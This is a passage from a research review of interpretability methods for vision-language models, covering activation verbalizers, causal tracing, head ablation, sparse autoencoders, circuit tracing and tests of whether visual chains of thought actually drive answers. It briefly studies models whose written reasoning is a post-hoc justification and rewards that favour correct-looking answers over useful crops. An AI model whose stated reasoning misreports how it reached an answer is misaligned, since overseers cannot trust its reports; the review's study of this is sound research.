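Li and colleagues then trained the model under study on biographies of invented people. The describing model had not learned these facts, so it could get them only from the activations. When the attributes were also invented, both methods scored zero on all six types of question. The researchers also did the reverse, training only the describing model on the biographies. The trained method then gave the favourite food stated in the biography 45% of the time, although the model under study had never learned it.

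Karvonen and colleagues ran a similar test with their more broadly trained models. The prompt contained only an invented person's name, and the describing model had to state facts such as the person's favourite food. Training raised accuracy from about 5% to about 14% for three open models, and accuracy was 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5. This suggests that some of the words come from the activations. But Karvonen and colleagues report that the describing model often guesses wrong without expressing uncertainty.

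*Universal Activation Verbalizer* (2026) tries to separate the two sources by removing components. It attributes the factual content to the adapter that converts activations into input for the describing model, and finds that tuning the describing model mainly improves how it handles the task. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes errors of omission, or blind spots, where an activation contains a concept that the describing model fails to put into words. An answer that doesn't mention a concept is therefore weak evidence that the activation lacked it.

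Another way to test a description is to rebuild the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one model to turn an activation h into a text z and another to turn z back into an activation, AR(z). Training reduces the error

‖h − AR(z)‖².

The rebuilt activations captured 60% to 80% of the variation in the originals. In one test, Claude Opus 4.6 was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit to a mouse in the description of the activation, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference between the two to the model's activity. This changed the rhyme about half the time.

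The descriptions also contained false claims about the input, although these usually fitted its general theme. More fundamentally, *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* argues that a description might say the model believes it is being tested when the activation represents only that the prompt looks artificial, and that rebuilding or editing the activation would not reveal the error.

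*Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a control similar to that of Li and colleagues. In one task, a language model must identify the native language of someone who wrote an essay in English. The researchers ask the question in 32 phrasings, giving the model either the essay or the descriptions of the activations. If the model can answer from the essay alone, a correct answer from the descriptions does not show that they reveal anything hidden.

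### Describing activity inside a VLM

Researchers have so far used these trained methods mostly to study language models. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) list extending them to VLMs as future work. Their own method doesn't require further training of the model that writes the descriptions. They give a VLM a plain white image, add one feature from a sparse autoencoder to the activity of its image encoder, and ask the VLM to describe what it sees. Because the image is empty, the description should come from either the feature or the language model's tendencies.

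As a control, Ferrando and colleagues repeated the procedure with random vectors of the same strength. They generated images from each description and measured how strongly the images activated the original feature. The average was 0.353 for descriptions of real features and 0.008 for the random vectors, so most of the effect did not come from the prompt or the disturbance itself.

Ferrando and colleagues also gave the VLM the white image with no feature added. The two smaller versions of Gemma 3 correctly described a blank space, but the largest, which wrote the best descriptions of real features overall, described a stylised bird in flight. Their controls support the method on average, but anyone who gets the description "a bird" for a single feature should check what the model writes with no feature added.

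*LatentLens* avoids this problem because no model composes the description. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) ran about three million captions through the language model inside a VLM and stored the vector it computed for each word in context. They then compared an image patch's vector with the stored ones and retrieved the closest matches. For a patch of a building, one match was "stories", from a caption about a building with many stories.

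GPT-5 judged whether the retrieved words fitted the image. It rated 68% of patches as interpretable on average across 15 VLMs, compared with 32% and 24% for two older methods that compare patches with isolated vocabulary items. Its judgements agreed substantially with human judgements. The criterion was lenient, because a patch counted as interpretable if one of its five words fitted, even if that word referred to something elsewhere in the image. A fitting word is evidence that the vector encodes a concept, but the VLM may not use that concept in its answer.

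Feucht, Krojer and colleagues (2026), in *Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics*, tested whether such words matter to the output. They identified the attention heads that VLMs use to read printed text. When they redirected these heads to a bird's wing, Qwen3-VL-8B produced the word "feathers". They also combined the heads' weights into a matrix that can produce words for any image patch. On a test of locating objects in photos, the matrix scored 0.407 for Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.302 for a matrix made from random heads and 0.374 for a simpler method without the matrix. On the smaller Qwen3-VL-2B, the matrix did no better than the simpler method (0.463 against 0.462).

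Using the matrix in reverse gives a vector for a chosen word, which Feucht and colleagues used to edit the model's activity. To replace an ant with an iPod, they changed each patch's activation a to

a* = a − λ v_ant + αλ v_iPod,

where λ measures how strongly the ant vector is present in a, and α controls the strength of the replacement. Patches with no trace of the ant stay almost unchanged. With α = 4, Qwen3-VL-2B described "an iPod resting on a green plant stem" and gave it the ant's reddish-brown colour. The edited vectors therefore affected which object the model named, while information about colour and background remained. The edits worked best with α above 1, perhaps because some information about the ant remained outside the vector that Feucht and colleagues had removed.

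## Interventions inside the model

Feucht and colleagues edited a VLM's internal activity and checked whether its description changed. This kind of experiment compares two runs with the same weights and input, but in one of them the researcher changes something inside the model. If the answers differ, that change caused the difference. An attention map cannot provide this evidence because it records only one run, in which a patch may receive a lot of attention without affecting the answer. Hiding part of a photo also supports a causal claim, but only about the input, not about how the model processes it.

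### Causal tracing

Researchers use causal tracing to find the internal states that carry the information behind an answer. Palit, Pandey and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Vision-Language Mechanistic Interpretability*, adapted it from language models to BLIP, a VLM that answered their questions in one word. They ran BLIP three times for each photo and question:

1. In the clean run, BLIP received the photo and a question such as "What is the color of the animal?"
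2. In the corrupted run, they multiplied the embeddings of all 577 image patches by random noise, so that BLIP answered wrongly.
3. In the patched run, they kept the noise but overwrote one internal state (the vector for one token at one layer) with its value from the clean run.

They then measured how far the probability p of the correct answer recovered:

recovery = (p_patched − p_corrupted) / (p_clean − p_corrupted).

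Suppose the probability of "brown" is 0.9 in the clean run, 0.1 in the corrupted run and 0.5 in the patched run. Recovery is (0.5 − 0.1) / (0.9 − 0.1) = 0.5, so restoring that single state recovers half of the probability lost to the noise.

Palit and colleagues averaged the results over 200 questions about colour. Most of the recovery came from restoring states in the last of the 12 layers that process the question and the last three of the 12 that produce the answer. BLIP may not use the image until these layers, or its last layers may override weaker effects from earlier ones. Restoring one early state may also have little effect because all the others are still corrupted.

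The amount of noise also matters, because too little leaves hardly anything to recover and too much makes recovery impossible. *What Do VLMs NOTICE?* (2024) replaced the noise with a second ordinary image, such as a goat in place of a puppy. *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) still used noise, adding enough to the image tokens of four families of VLMs to reduce accuracy to chance.

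In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) asked VLMs whether a request was safe given an image. They used pairs of images that differed only in one small region, typically less than 3% of the image. In one pair, only the colour of a traffic light differs. When they added noise to the unsafe image instead of replacing it with the safe one, the verdict changed to "safe" in only 28 of the 66 cases where a model had judged both original images correctly.

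They then copied states from the safe run into the unsafe run, layer by layer. In early layers, the information that decided the verdict was in the edited region. In middle layers it was in the text after the image, and from a certain layer on it was in the final input token, from which the model predicts its answer.

The three main models judged an unsafe image to be safe 78 times. In 61 of these cases, the model still correctly answered a question about the hazard, such as "Is the traffic light red?" In 54, it also answered correctly for the safe image, so it was not just answering "yes" every time. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues concluded that the information was getting lost between the image and the text after it. To test this, they strengthened the attention from that text to selected image tokens. This corrected 32 of 59 missed hazards, compared with at most 18 for four other methods.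 The result supports their conclusion, although the method failed in almost half of the cases.

### Two routes from image to answer

In *Arbitration Failure, Not Perceptual Blindness*, Nooralahzadeh, Rohanian and colleagues (2026) found a different pattern. They gave VLMs photos of objects in unusual colours, such as a blue banana, and replaced internal states with those the model produced for a photo of the same object in its usual colour. Replacing only the final token's state changed the answer from "blue" to "yellow" in 0% to 1% of cases. Replacing the states of all tokens changed it in 60% to 84%.

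The higher figure is expected, because replacing every state at one layer with those from the yellow-banana run gives the later layers exactly what they would have received from that photo. Replacing the image and text tokens separately is more informative. Replacing the image tokens alone had at least 70% of the full effect in all nine models tested, while replacing the text tokens changed at most 2% of answers, so the text tokens were not passing on the colour in this task.

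Salazar, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Pathways of Visual Information Flow in Vision-Language Models*, offer a way to reconcile such results. They distinguish a direct route, in which visual information passes from the image tokens to the final token, from a text route, in which it passes through the question's tokens first. To find out which route a model uses, they chose two photos that call for different answers to the same question. They ran the model on one photo but replaced the states of the text tokens, at every layer, with those from a run on the other. If the answer matched the second photo, the model was using the text route.

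They also blocked each route by setting the relevant attention weights to zero. The table gives their results for Qwen3-VL-4B on natural photos.

| Task | Answers that followed the text tokens | Accuracy change, direct route blocked | Accuracy change, image-to-text attention blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name an object | 3.3% | +1.4 points | −2.7 points |
| Say how two objects are placed | 91.4% | −1.5 points | −34.9 points |
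| Say where in the photo an object is | 89.9% | +3.6 points | −18.3 points |

The model relied almost entirely on the direct route to name objects, but blocking that route did not reduce its accuracy because it had a backup through the text tokens. When Salazar and colleagues replaced the photo with noise but kept the text tokens' states from the original run, the model still named 81.9% of the objects correctly. Anyone who had only blocked the direct route would have wrongly concluded that the model did not use it.

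They therefore treat blocking as a test of whether a route is necessary, and swapping states between two ordinary runs as a test of whether the model normally uses it. The route can also change with the prompt. The model relied more on the text route to name objects when the question included a list of possible answers, so a finding about how a VLM recognises objects may apply only to one way of asking the question.

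### Switching off attention heads

Researchers can also remove a component and see what the model can no longer do. *Mechanisms of Prompt-Induced Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applied this method to an error in which a VLM correctly counts three waterlilies in a photo but describes four when asked to "describe the four waterlilies".

The researchers tested three VLMs with about 7 billion parameters each. They used only photos whose objects the model had counted correctly, and overstated the number in the prompt by one to five. They switched off one attention head at a time by replacing its output with an average, and recorded how often the model changed from the prompt's number to the true one. They then switched off the most effective heads together, three in Qwen2-VL and ten in each of the other models. As a control, they switched off the same number of randomly chosen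 heads from the same layers.

| Answers that repeated the wrong number | LLaVA-OneVision | Qwen2-VL | Janus-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| All heads on | 42.6% | 56.5% | 64.1% |
| Random heads off | 37.8% | 54.6% | 58.3% |
| Selected heads off | 1.4% | 3.2% | 10.2% |

The share of answers with the true number rose to 71–78%. Accuracy on ordinary counting questions improved by 4.4 points in LLaVA-OneVision and changed by less than one point in the other models. The selected heads therefore contributed to the copying but were not necessary for counting.

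The researchers chose these heads for their effect on counting, so a test on a different task is more convincing. They tested the same heads on prompts that named the wrong colour, such as purple for a yellow banana. The share of responses that repeated the wrong colour fell from 99% to 5% in LLaVA-OneVision, from 80% to 20% in Qwen2-VL and from 85% to 45% in Janus-Pro.

The attention patterns of these heads had shown no consistent link with either copying the prompt or using the image, so a heatmap would not have identified them. Switching the heads off also changed what other parts of the model did, including how much attention went to the image. The researchers did not trace these effects, so the experiment shows that the heads matter for copying but not exactly how.

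The choice of replacement value can affect the result. An average keeps the activity close to its usual size, while zero may be a value that the rest of the network does not normally receive. *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers* (2026) reports that setting certain tokens to zero in image-only models exaggerates how much the models depend on the content of those tokens.

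### Reading image tokens through the output layer

At its last step, a language model multiplies a vector by an output matrix W to get a score for every token in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same matrix to a vector h from an earlier layer:

scores = W · h.

The highest-scoring token is a rough label for what the vector represents. In an example from *Encoded but Unused* (2026), image patches showing a plate give the tokens "plate", "white" and "round", but only from the middle layers on.

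Neo, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Interpreting Visual Information Processing in Vision-Language Models*, measured how often the patches on an object gave the object's name. In LLaVA-1.5, an average of 23.7% did so at the best layer for each of 170 photos. In Qwen2-VL-2B, the figure was 6.5%. The criterion is strict. For example, patches of a patterned sweater gave fragments such as "diam", apparently from "diamond", which would not count as the sweater's name.

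An image patch can contain visual information even when it decodes to a meaningless word. *When Language Overwrites Vision* (2026) found that patches in late layers decoded to commas and words such as "a" and "in". After the researchers removed a component associated with text in general, the same patches decoded to "bench", "refrigerator" and "deck".

The logit lens does not change the model, so it cannot show whether the model's answer depends on the information it finds. Neo and colleagues applied it to a photo of apples and found numbers in the tokens of background patches, possibly a count of the apples. When they replaced those tokens with an average token, the model's description did not change.

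Neo and colleagues used the same replacement to find where LLaVA-1.5 holds the information it needs to identify an object. Replacing the tokens at the object's location and immediately around it, 33 on average, made the model stop mentioning 72% of the objects it had previously included in its descriptions. Replacing the 40 tokens that a gradient-based attribution method ranked highest had this effect for 49% of the objects, and replacing 40 random tokens did so for 2%. The comparison somewhat favours the object's own location, because they had kept only photos in which hiding the object made the model fail to identify it. Still, most of the information evidently stayed in the tokens at or near the object's location, even though the image encoder was able to spread it to others.

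### Sparse autoencoders and steering

The individual numbers in a VLM's activations are hard to interpret, because one number may be high for both mobile phones and rulers. A sparse autoencoder rewrites an activation v as a longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activation from that list:

f = ReLU(W_encᵀ(v − b))

v̂ = W_decᵀ f + b.

The matrices W_enc and W_dec and the vector b are learned. In the simplest version, training minimises

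‖v − v̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁,

where the first term is the reconstruction error, ‖f‖₁ is the sum of the feature strengths, and λ sets how strongly training favours sparsity. Suppose λ is 0.2. A reconstruction with an error of 0.1 and feature strengths adding up to 6 costs 0.1 + 0.2 × 6 = 1.3. A less accurate one, with an error of 0.5 and strengths adding up to 3, costs 0.5 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.1, so training prefers it.

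*Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to CLIP's image encoder. The method limits how many features can be active at once instead of using the λ penalty. To label a feature, the researchers looked at the images that activated it most strongly. If these all show pencils, "pencil" is a reasonable label.

They then steered LLaVA-1.5, which uses CLIP's encoder. They gave it a plain white image and the instruction "Write me a short love poem", set the pencil feature to a chosen strength in every patch, and rebuilt the activations. As the strength increased, the poem first took on attributes of pencils and eventually mentioned only pencils.

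To test this more systematically, the researchers asked LLaVA to say in one word what the white image showed, while steering 1,000 features one at a time. They used CLIP to measure how well each answer matched the 16 images that most strongly activated the steered feature. The average similarity was 0.212 without steering and 0.259 with it. For comparison, it was 0.185 for random pairs of images and class names and 0.283 for correct pairs. Steering closed about two thirds of the gap between the unsteered answers and the correct pairs. The features came from CLIP, which also scored the answers, so a separate scoring model would have made the test stronger.

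The poem shows that the pencil feature can influence what LLaVA writes, but not that LLaVA uses this feature when it receives a photo of a pencil. Weakening a feature while LLaVA processes a real photo provides better evidence of such use. The researchers gave LLaVA a photo of knives and strawberries on a cutting board and gradually lowered the knife feature to negative values. LLaVA first described the knives as wooden utensils and then left them out, while still mentioning the board and the strawberries.

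Strong steering can push a model's activity outside its normal range. For example, a feature that represents the presence of knives would not normally be negative. *Sparse CLIP* (2026) found that boosting features steers a VLM's output effectively but risks corrupting the model. If the output changes only at extreme steering strengths, the change may reveal little about the model's ordinary behaviour.

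The features also depend on the autoencoder's training. The researchers behind the pencil experiment separately trained autoencoders on CLIP's last layer with different limits on the number of active features. The autoencoder captured 31% of the variation in that layer's activations with a limit of one, 67% with 20 and 75% with 50, but the individual features became less specific as the limit rose. Feature labels can also be wrong. *Steering LLMs?* (2026), which is about language models, reports that features steer much better when researchers label them using annotated datasets instead of a language model's descriptions. When steering fails, the cause may therefore be the label rather than the feature.

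Practical results for VLMs are mixed so far. Nooralahzadeh and colleagues tried steering, with and without an autoencoder, to make models report the colour in the image. The best improvement was 3.8%, and some settings made results worse. More recently, *Dr. No* (2026) used features associated with answering and abstaining to control whether a VLM answers a question.

### Circuit tracing

*A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models* (2025) points out that finding one important component does not show how it works together with others. Circuit tracing is an attempt to map the connections between components. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) introduced the first framework for doing this in VLMs and applied it to Gemma 3 4B.

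Between attention steps, a transformer processes each token separately in a component called an MLP. Yang and colleagues replaced each MLP with a transcoder, a network that learns to produce the same output from the same input through a small number of active features. They then fixed the attention weights at their values for one prompt. This makes the effect of one feature on a later one a simple product:

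contribution = strength of the earlier feature × weight of the connection.

If a "planet" feature has a strength of 4 and its connection to a "Mars" feature has a weight of 0.5, it contributes 4 × 0.5 = 2 to the "Mars" feature. These contributions form a graph that leads from the image to the answer. People then examine the features, group similar ones and label the groups.

Yang and colleagues tested a graph for a photo of Mars with the prompt "This is the planet" by suppressing the Mars features in the middle layers and activating features they had found with a photo of Earth. The later features and the output changed to ones related to Earth.

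They also traced a common error, where the model says a hand with six fingers has five. The graph contained a path from the image, through a feature for both the look of a hand and the number five, to the answer "5". They found no feature for six objects. The model seems to have associated hands with five instead of counting the fingers, perhaps because the image encoder did not pass on the extra one.

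These are case studies of one model, and the researchers judged them mostly by inspecting the outputs. They also ran the interventions on the version with transcoders, so the results show causes in that version and apply to the original only as far as the transcoders approximate it. The graph does not explain why the model attended where it did, because the researchers held the attention weights fixed. The work is also slow, since computing the data needed to label about 1,000 features in one graph took 20 hours on a high-end graphics processor, and people still had to interpret the features.

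Quantitative tests are becoming more common. *Same Task, Different Circuits* (2025) compared circuits for the same task in image and text form, keeping the smallest ones that reached 80% on a measure of faithfulness to the full model. In *Transcoders Trace Visual Grounding and Hallucinations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), Damianos, Voukoutis and colleagues checked whether transcoders exaggerate the role of the image. They asked Gemma 3 4B questions such as "What is the capital of France?" alongside unrelated photos. Removing the image patches that their method ranked highest hardly changed the probability of the answer, as expected with an irrelevant photo.

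Damianos and colleagues also tried to predict hallucinations from five properties of the graphs, such as how far apart the connected tokens were. On 150 answers, their classifier scored 0.68, where chance is 0.5. The graphs contain some information about hallucinations, but too little to identify them reliably.

### From small open models to frontier models

All these methods need access to a model's internal activity, so outside researchers use models with public weights. The largest model in these experiments has 72 billion parameters, and most have between 3 and 32 billion. Some findings hold across this range. Salazar and colleagues replicated their main results in three model families and at sizes up to 32 billion parameters. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues found the same three stages in models with 3 to 32 billion parameters.

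Other results change with model size. In Nooralahzadeh and colleagues' tests, InternVL2 scored the colour in the image higher than the object's usual colour in 58% of cases with 8 billion parameters and in 87% with 26 billion. An error common in a small model may be rare in a larger one, and different components may cause it.

Most of these experiments also measure a single output token, such as "Yes", "5" or "blue". This makes cause and effect easier to measure but leaves out the long answers and step-by-step reasoning that current VLMs produce. *FLIP* (2026) notes that even for one token, the conclusion can depend on which behaviour, measure, examples and kind of ablation the researchers choose.

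## Written visual reasoning and whether the image supports it

Current VLMs often write a long passage of reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this passage a chain of thought. PJ-X, e-UG and NLX-GPT wrote their reasons only after choosing an answer, so the reasons could not influence it. A chain of thought can, because its words are part of the input from which the model predicts the answer. For an image I, a question q, a chain R and an answer y,

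p(R, y | I, q) = p(R | I, q) × p(y | I, q, R).

In the last factor, the answer depends on the chain but also directly on the image and the question. The model can therefore use its written reasoning or give the same answer it would have given without it.

### Training on correct answers

Users first obtained chains of thought by asking for them in the prompt. Many models now learn to write them through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out different outputs and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, describe the usual reward, which has one part for a correct final answer and one for following the required format:

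reward = r_accuracy + r_format.

GRPO, a common training method, samples several reasoning chains for the same question and compares each chain's reward with the group's average. Suppose a model writes eight chains in the right format, and six end in the correct answer. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one 0, the average accuracy reward is 0.75. Training then makes the six correct chains more likely, in proportion to 1 − 0.75 = 0.25, and the other two less likely, in proportion to 0.75. If one of the six mentions a dog that isn't in the photo, it gets the same credit as the other five.

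### Cropping, zooming and drawing

OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April 2025, added images to the chain of thought. OpenAI's *Thinking with images* (2025) describes how the models crop, enlarge and rotate a user's photo while reasoning, then use the edited picture as further input. This approach scored 95.7% on V*, a benchmark of questions about small details in high-resolution photos. OpenAI also reported unnecessary image operations and basic perception errors. Both models are no longer available in ChatGPT.

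*Spatial Latent Reasoning for Embodied Reference Understanding* (2026) traces the idea from text-only reasoning chains to Visual Sketchpad (2024), which lets models draw, and DeepEyes (2025), which learned to use image tools through reinforcement learning. *Monet* (2025) distinguishes methods that show the model part of the original image again from those that create something new, such as an added line or a generated picture.

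Cropping a photo can make a detail easier to use, even though the crop contains nothing that wasn't in the photo. When one token covers a large square of the image, as in Gemma 3, a small road sign may share its token with the wall behind it. Zooming in makes the sign fill many tokens.

Tools for cropping, zooming and measuring images still help some current models. The company Prime Intellect tested them on 2,000 visual questions, according to a Chinese news report, *研究提出 Visual Harness 视觉框架* (杨, 2026). At the highest reasoning effort, the tools raised the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna from 57.1% to 63.5%. With the tools, Qwen models solved more questions at least once in eight attempts, but their accuracy on a single attempt did not improve.

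The gain can be much larger in tasks with many steps. *VISTA* (He, 2026) gave Claude Opus 5.0 a store of everything it had seen, from which it could retrieve and rearrange images as it reasoned. The model's efficiency score on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of interactive games, rose from 40.68 to 100. Results like these show that the tools help overall, but not which image, if any, produced a particular answer.

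### Checking each step against the image

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to check the written steps. The method divides a chain into sentences and sorts them into perception steps, which describe something in the image, and reasoning steps, which draw a conclusion from what the chain has already stated. Only perception steps can match or contradict the image.

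A VLM acts as the judge. It first describes the image, then labels each sentence as perception or reasoning, and finally decides whether each perception step is true of the image. Uppaal and colleagues call this property "visual faithfulness", but it means that the step is grounded, not that it reports how the model reached its answer. Their main measure is the unfaithful perception rate:

UPR = false perception steps / all perception steps.

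The raters in e-ViL could only mark a whole explanation as untrue to the image, whereas this method locates the false sentence.

One of the paper's examples asks which of two solutions contains more solute particles. The model wrote that solution A has 5 particles and solution B has 4, and chose A. The completed annotation lists two perception steps, one of them false, so the UPR is 50%. If the picture actually shows 3 particles in B, the answer is still correct, although the model reached it through a false count.

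A model can also describe the image correctly and still give the wrong answer. Suppose the question is which solution is more concentrated, and the picture shows 5 particles in 50 ml for A and 4 particles in 20 ml for B. The model describes each solution correctly in one sentence, then chooses A because it has more particles. Its UPR is 0/2, or 0%, but the answer is wrong, since A has 0.1 particles per ml and B has 0.2.

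Uppaal and colleagues calculate the rate over a whole dataset, so longer chains count for more. For these two chains together, the rate would be (1 + 0) / (2 + 2) = 25%.

To test whether VLMs can judge reasoning chains, two members of the research team annotated 300 chains about mathematics, science and natural images. A chain had 5.7 sentences on average, of which just over three were perception steps and 0.6 were false. The researchers compared their counts with those of four VLM judges using the intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement.

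| Judge | Number of perception steps | Number of false steps |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.87 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 0.94 | 0.66 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.93 | 0.69 |

The judges were better at recognising a perception step than at deciding whether it was true. Claude 4 Sonnet's agreement on false steps ranged from 0.56 to 0.82, depending on the source of the questions. Because the comparison uses the number of false steps per chain, a judge could flag the wrong sentence and still agree perfectly with the humans. The figures support using the UPR to compare models, but they are weaker evidence that any particular flagged sentence is false.

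### Rewriting the false steps

Uppaal and colleagues also used a judge to correct chains while a model was writing them, without training the model further:

1. The model writes a chain, and a detector, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, looks for the first false perception step that matters to the question.
2. The model receives the chain up to that point, with the information that its last sentence is wrong, and rewrites the sentence. It has three attempts.
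3. The model continues from the new sentence, and the detector checks the rest in the same way.

They tested this on four VLMs with 7 billion parameters, all built from the same base model and trained to reason, and on three sets of multiple-choice questions about perception. Claude 4 Sonnet judged the results.

| Model and benchmark | UPR before | UPR after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
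| ThinkLite-VL, MMEvalPro | 13.4% | 4.8% | 78.7% | 82.8% |
| ThinkLite-VL, HallusionBench | 22.0% | 7.9% | 55.3% | 64.3% |
| ThinkLite-VL, MMVP | 8.4% | 1.7% | 35.0% | 39.7% |
| OpenVLThinker, MMVP | 11.8% | 2.3% | 50.7% | 47.7% |
| Ocean-R1, MMVP | 8.2% | 1.4% | 41.3% | 41.7% |
| MM-Eureka, MMVP | 6.9% | 3.1% | 30.7% | 37.3% |

The UPR fell by more than half in every case, and accuracy rose in all but one. But the detector and the final judge are closely related models. When Uppaal and colleagues scored the detector against Claude 4 Sonnet's labels, it reached an F1 score of 97.8 on false steps. The method therefore rewrites sentences until a model that almost always agrees with the final judge accepts them, and errors that both models miss would go uncounted.

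Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from the detector's better perception. If the question is whether a woman is wearing a hat and the model has written that she isn't, telling it that this sentence is wrong reveals the answer. When ThinkLite-VL had to detect its own errors on MMVP, the UPR fell only to 6.5% and accuracy dropped from 35.0% to 33.3%. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B as the detector, the UPR fell to 2.1% but accuracy dropped to 32.0%, so better-grounded chains did not reliably lead to better answers.

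The models also failed to correct 2,217 (40%) of the 5,532 steps that the detector flagged. Of the rest, 2,096 passed after one rewrite and 1,219 after two or three.

### Replacing the crops

To test whether a model's answer depends on its written chain of reasoning, researchers change part of the reasoning and see what happens to the answer. Checking the reasoning against the image doesn't show whether the answer depends on it.

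Liu and colleagues tested two models that zoom in on photos, DeepEyes and Pixel Reasoner. They replaced each crop with one from elsewhere in the photo and left the reasoning text unchanged. In a separate test, they kept the crops and had GPT-4o insert small mistakes into the text. On V*, the wrong crops lowered accuracy by about 1 point for DeepEyes and 1.6 points for Pixel Reasoner, and both drops could easily be chance. The altered text lowered accuracy by 13.1 and 8.2 points, respectively.

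This suggests that the models relied more on their text than on their crops. However, the two changes may not be equally severe, and the text can also carry information from a crop. If the model has already written "the car is red", replacing the picture of the car leaves that sentence in place.

Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Visual Tool-Use*, avoided the second problem by replacing the crops while the model was still reasoning. Each crop request returned a crop of the same shape from a random place in the photo, so the model's later reasoning could depend on the replacement. The table shows accuracy on V* for six open models. The last column gives the share of wrong-crop runs in which the model reached its crop limit.

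| | No tools | Correct crops | Wrong crops | Reached the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | 83.3% | 83.3% | 83.8% | 0% |
| Thyme | 80.2% | 83.2% | 82.2% | 0% |
| Pixel Reasoner | 81.2% | 84.8% | 82.7% | 0% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 82.0% | 86.4% | 38.2% | 50.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 84.2% | 91.1% | 30.4% | 59.2% |
| Mini-o3 | 82.3% | 87.8% | 23.6% | 84.8% |

DeepEyes performed equally well with correct crops, wrong crops and no crops, so its crops explain little about its answers. Mini-o3 and the Qwen3-VL models clearly responded to the crops. They often generated text stating that a crop did not match their request, then generated another request and ran out of attempts without answering. When Wang and colleagues forced them to answer at that point, accuracy recovered somewhat but stayed well below normal.

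A large drop therefore shows that wrong crops disrupt a model, but not that correct ones help it. To measure how much a crop helps, Wang and colleagues subtracted the probability of the most likely wrong option from that of the correct option. For each crop, they compared this gap after the real crop with the gap after a random one. Suppose the gap is 0.20 before the crop, 0.85 after the real one and 0.35 after a random one. The content of the real crop then contributed 0.85 − 0.35 = 0.50. The other 0.15 (0.35 − 0.20) came from asking for a crop and getting any picture.

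In DeepEyes, the gap grew by an average of 0.41 after a real crop and 0.36 after a random one. For Qwen3-VL-8B, the averages were 0.20 and 0.001, so the crop's content mattered much more. But in 64% of cases, Qwen3-VL-8B requested a crop when the gap was already above 0.95 and could hardly grow further. In 71% of its runs on V*, either the model was already this certain before the first crop or no crop contributed measurably. In another 21%, crops helped and the model stopped at a sensible point. These runs account for essentially all of its improvement over answering without tools.

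Liu and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both suspect that the training reward leads to unhelpful crops, because it depends on a correct answer and the expected format but not on whether the crops are useful. Wang and colleagues did not test this, but Liu and colleagues provide some evidence by training copies of one model with different rewards. When the reward encouraged zooming without checking the result, the share of runs whose crops contained enough information to answer the question fell sharply.

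### Corrupting drawings and generated images

The step-by-step measurements require access to a model's probabilities, and Wang and colleagues tested no closed models. Yan, Yan and colleagues (2026) included closed models in *See2Think*. On 1,200 problems, a model could ask for a crop, a highlight or an extra line, and a separate program edited the picture and returned it. In one condition, the program returned a natural-looking but wrong picture.

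| Accuracy | Text reasoning only | Edit requested, no picture returned | Edited picture returned | Wrong picture returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 48.0% | 44.6% | 42.3% |
| o3 | 43.5% | 40.8% | 43.8% | 39.3% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 57.0% | 58.2% | 56.2% | 53.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 38.7% | 37.2% | 35.7% | 34.8% |

Wrong pictures lowered overall accuracy by only 0.9 to 4.5 points, yet 32.7% to 54.2% of answers changed, depending on the model. Accuracy can stay nearly the same when many answers change, because some changes replace one wrong answer with another and others correct an error. Some answers would also differ between two ordinary runs, so the wrong pictures may not have caused every change. The effect on accuracy was clearest for questions about objects in three-dimensional scenes, where average accuracy across the four models fell from 63.6% to 50.0%.

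The properly edited pictures often didn't help either. On geometry problems, GPT-5.5 scored 81% with text alone and 46% with edited pictures, partly because the editing program often failed to carry out requests accurately. The experiment is therefore weaker evidence about models that come with their own reliable tools. Still, it shows that a picture can change a model's answers without improving them.

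Some models do depend heavily on their intermediate images. *VBVR-Pro* (2026) examined a model that generates images as it works towards a final image. Removing or corrupting an intermediate image did more damage than removing the accompanying text or making it inconsistent. This is consistent with the images holding the current state of the problem and the text playing a supporting role. How much a visible step contributes varies between models and tasks, so researchers have to measure it for each.

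### When a grounded chain is not the cause

Every step of a chain can be grounded in the image even if the chain did not produce the answer. If a model chooses "surfing" because of the blue water and then accurately describes the board and the wave, its UPR is still zero. Uppaal and colleagues acknowledge that a model's internal state may lead directly to its answer, with the chain serving as a later justification.

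Wang and colleagues found signs of such early decisions. When the crops made no measurable contribution or the model was already almost certain, the text before the crop had committed to the final answer in about 58% of runs. When the crops helped, it had done so in about 28%.

An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows that a model's image crops can become much better evidence for its answers even though the model can usually reach those answers without them. Building on Pixel Reasoner's training method, they added a reward for crops that were small but sufficient for another VLM to answer the question. On V*, 75.9% of the new model's runs had sufficient crops, compared with 41.0% for Pixel Reasoner. Replacing the new model's crops with wrong ones still lowered its score by only 3.7 points, while mistakes in the text lowered it by 17.8.

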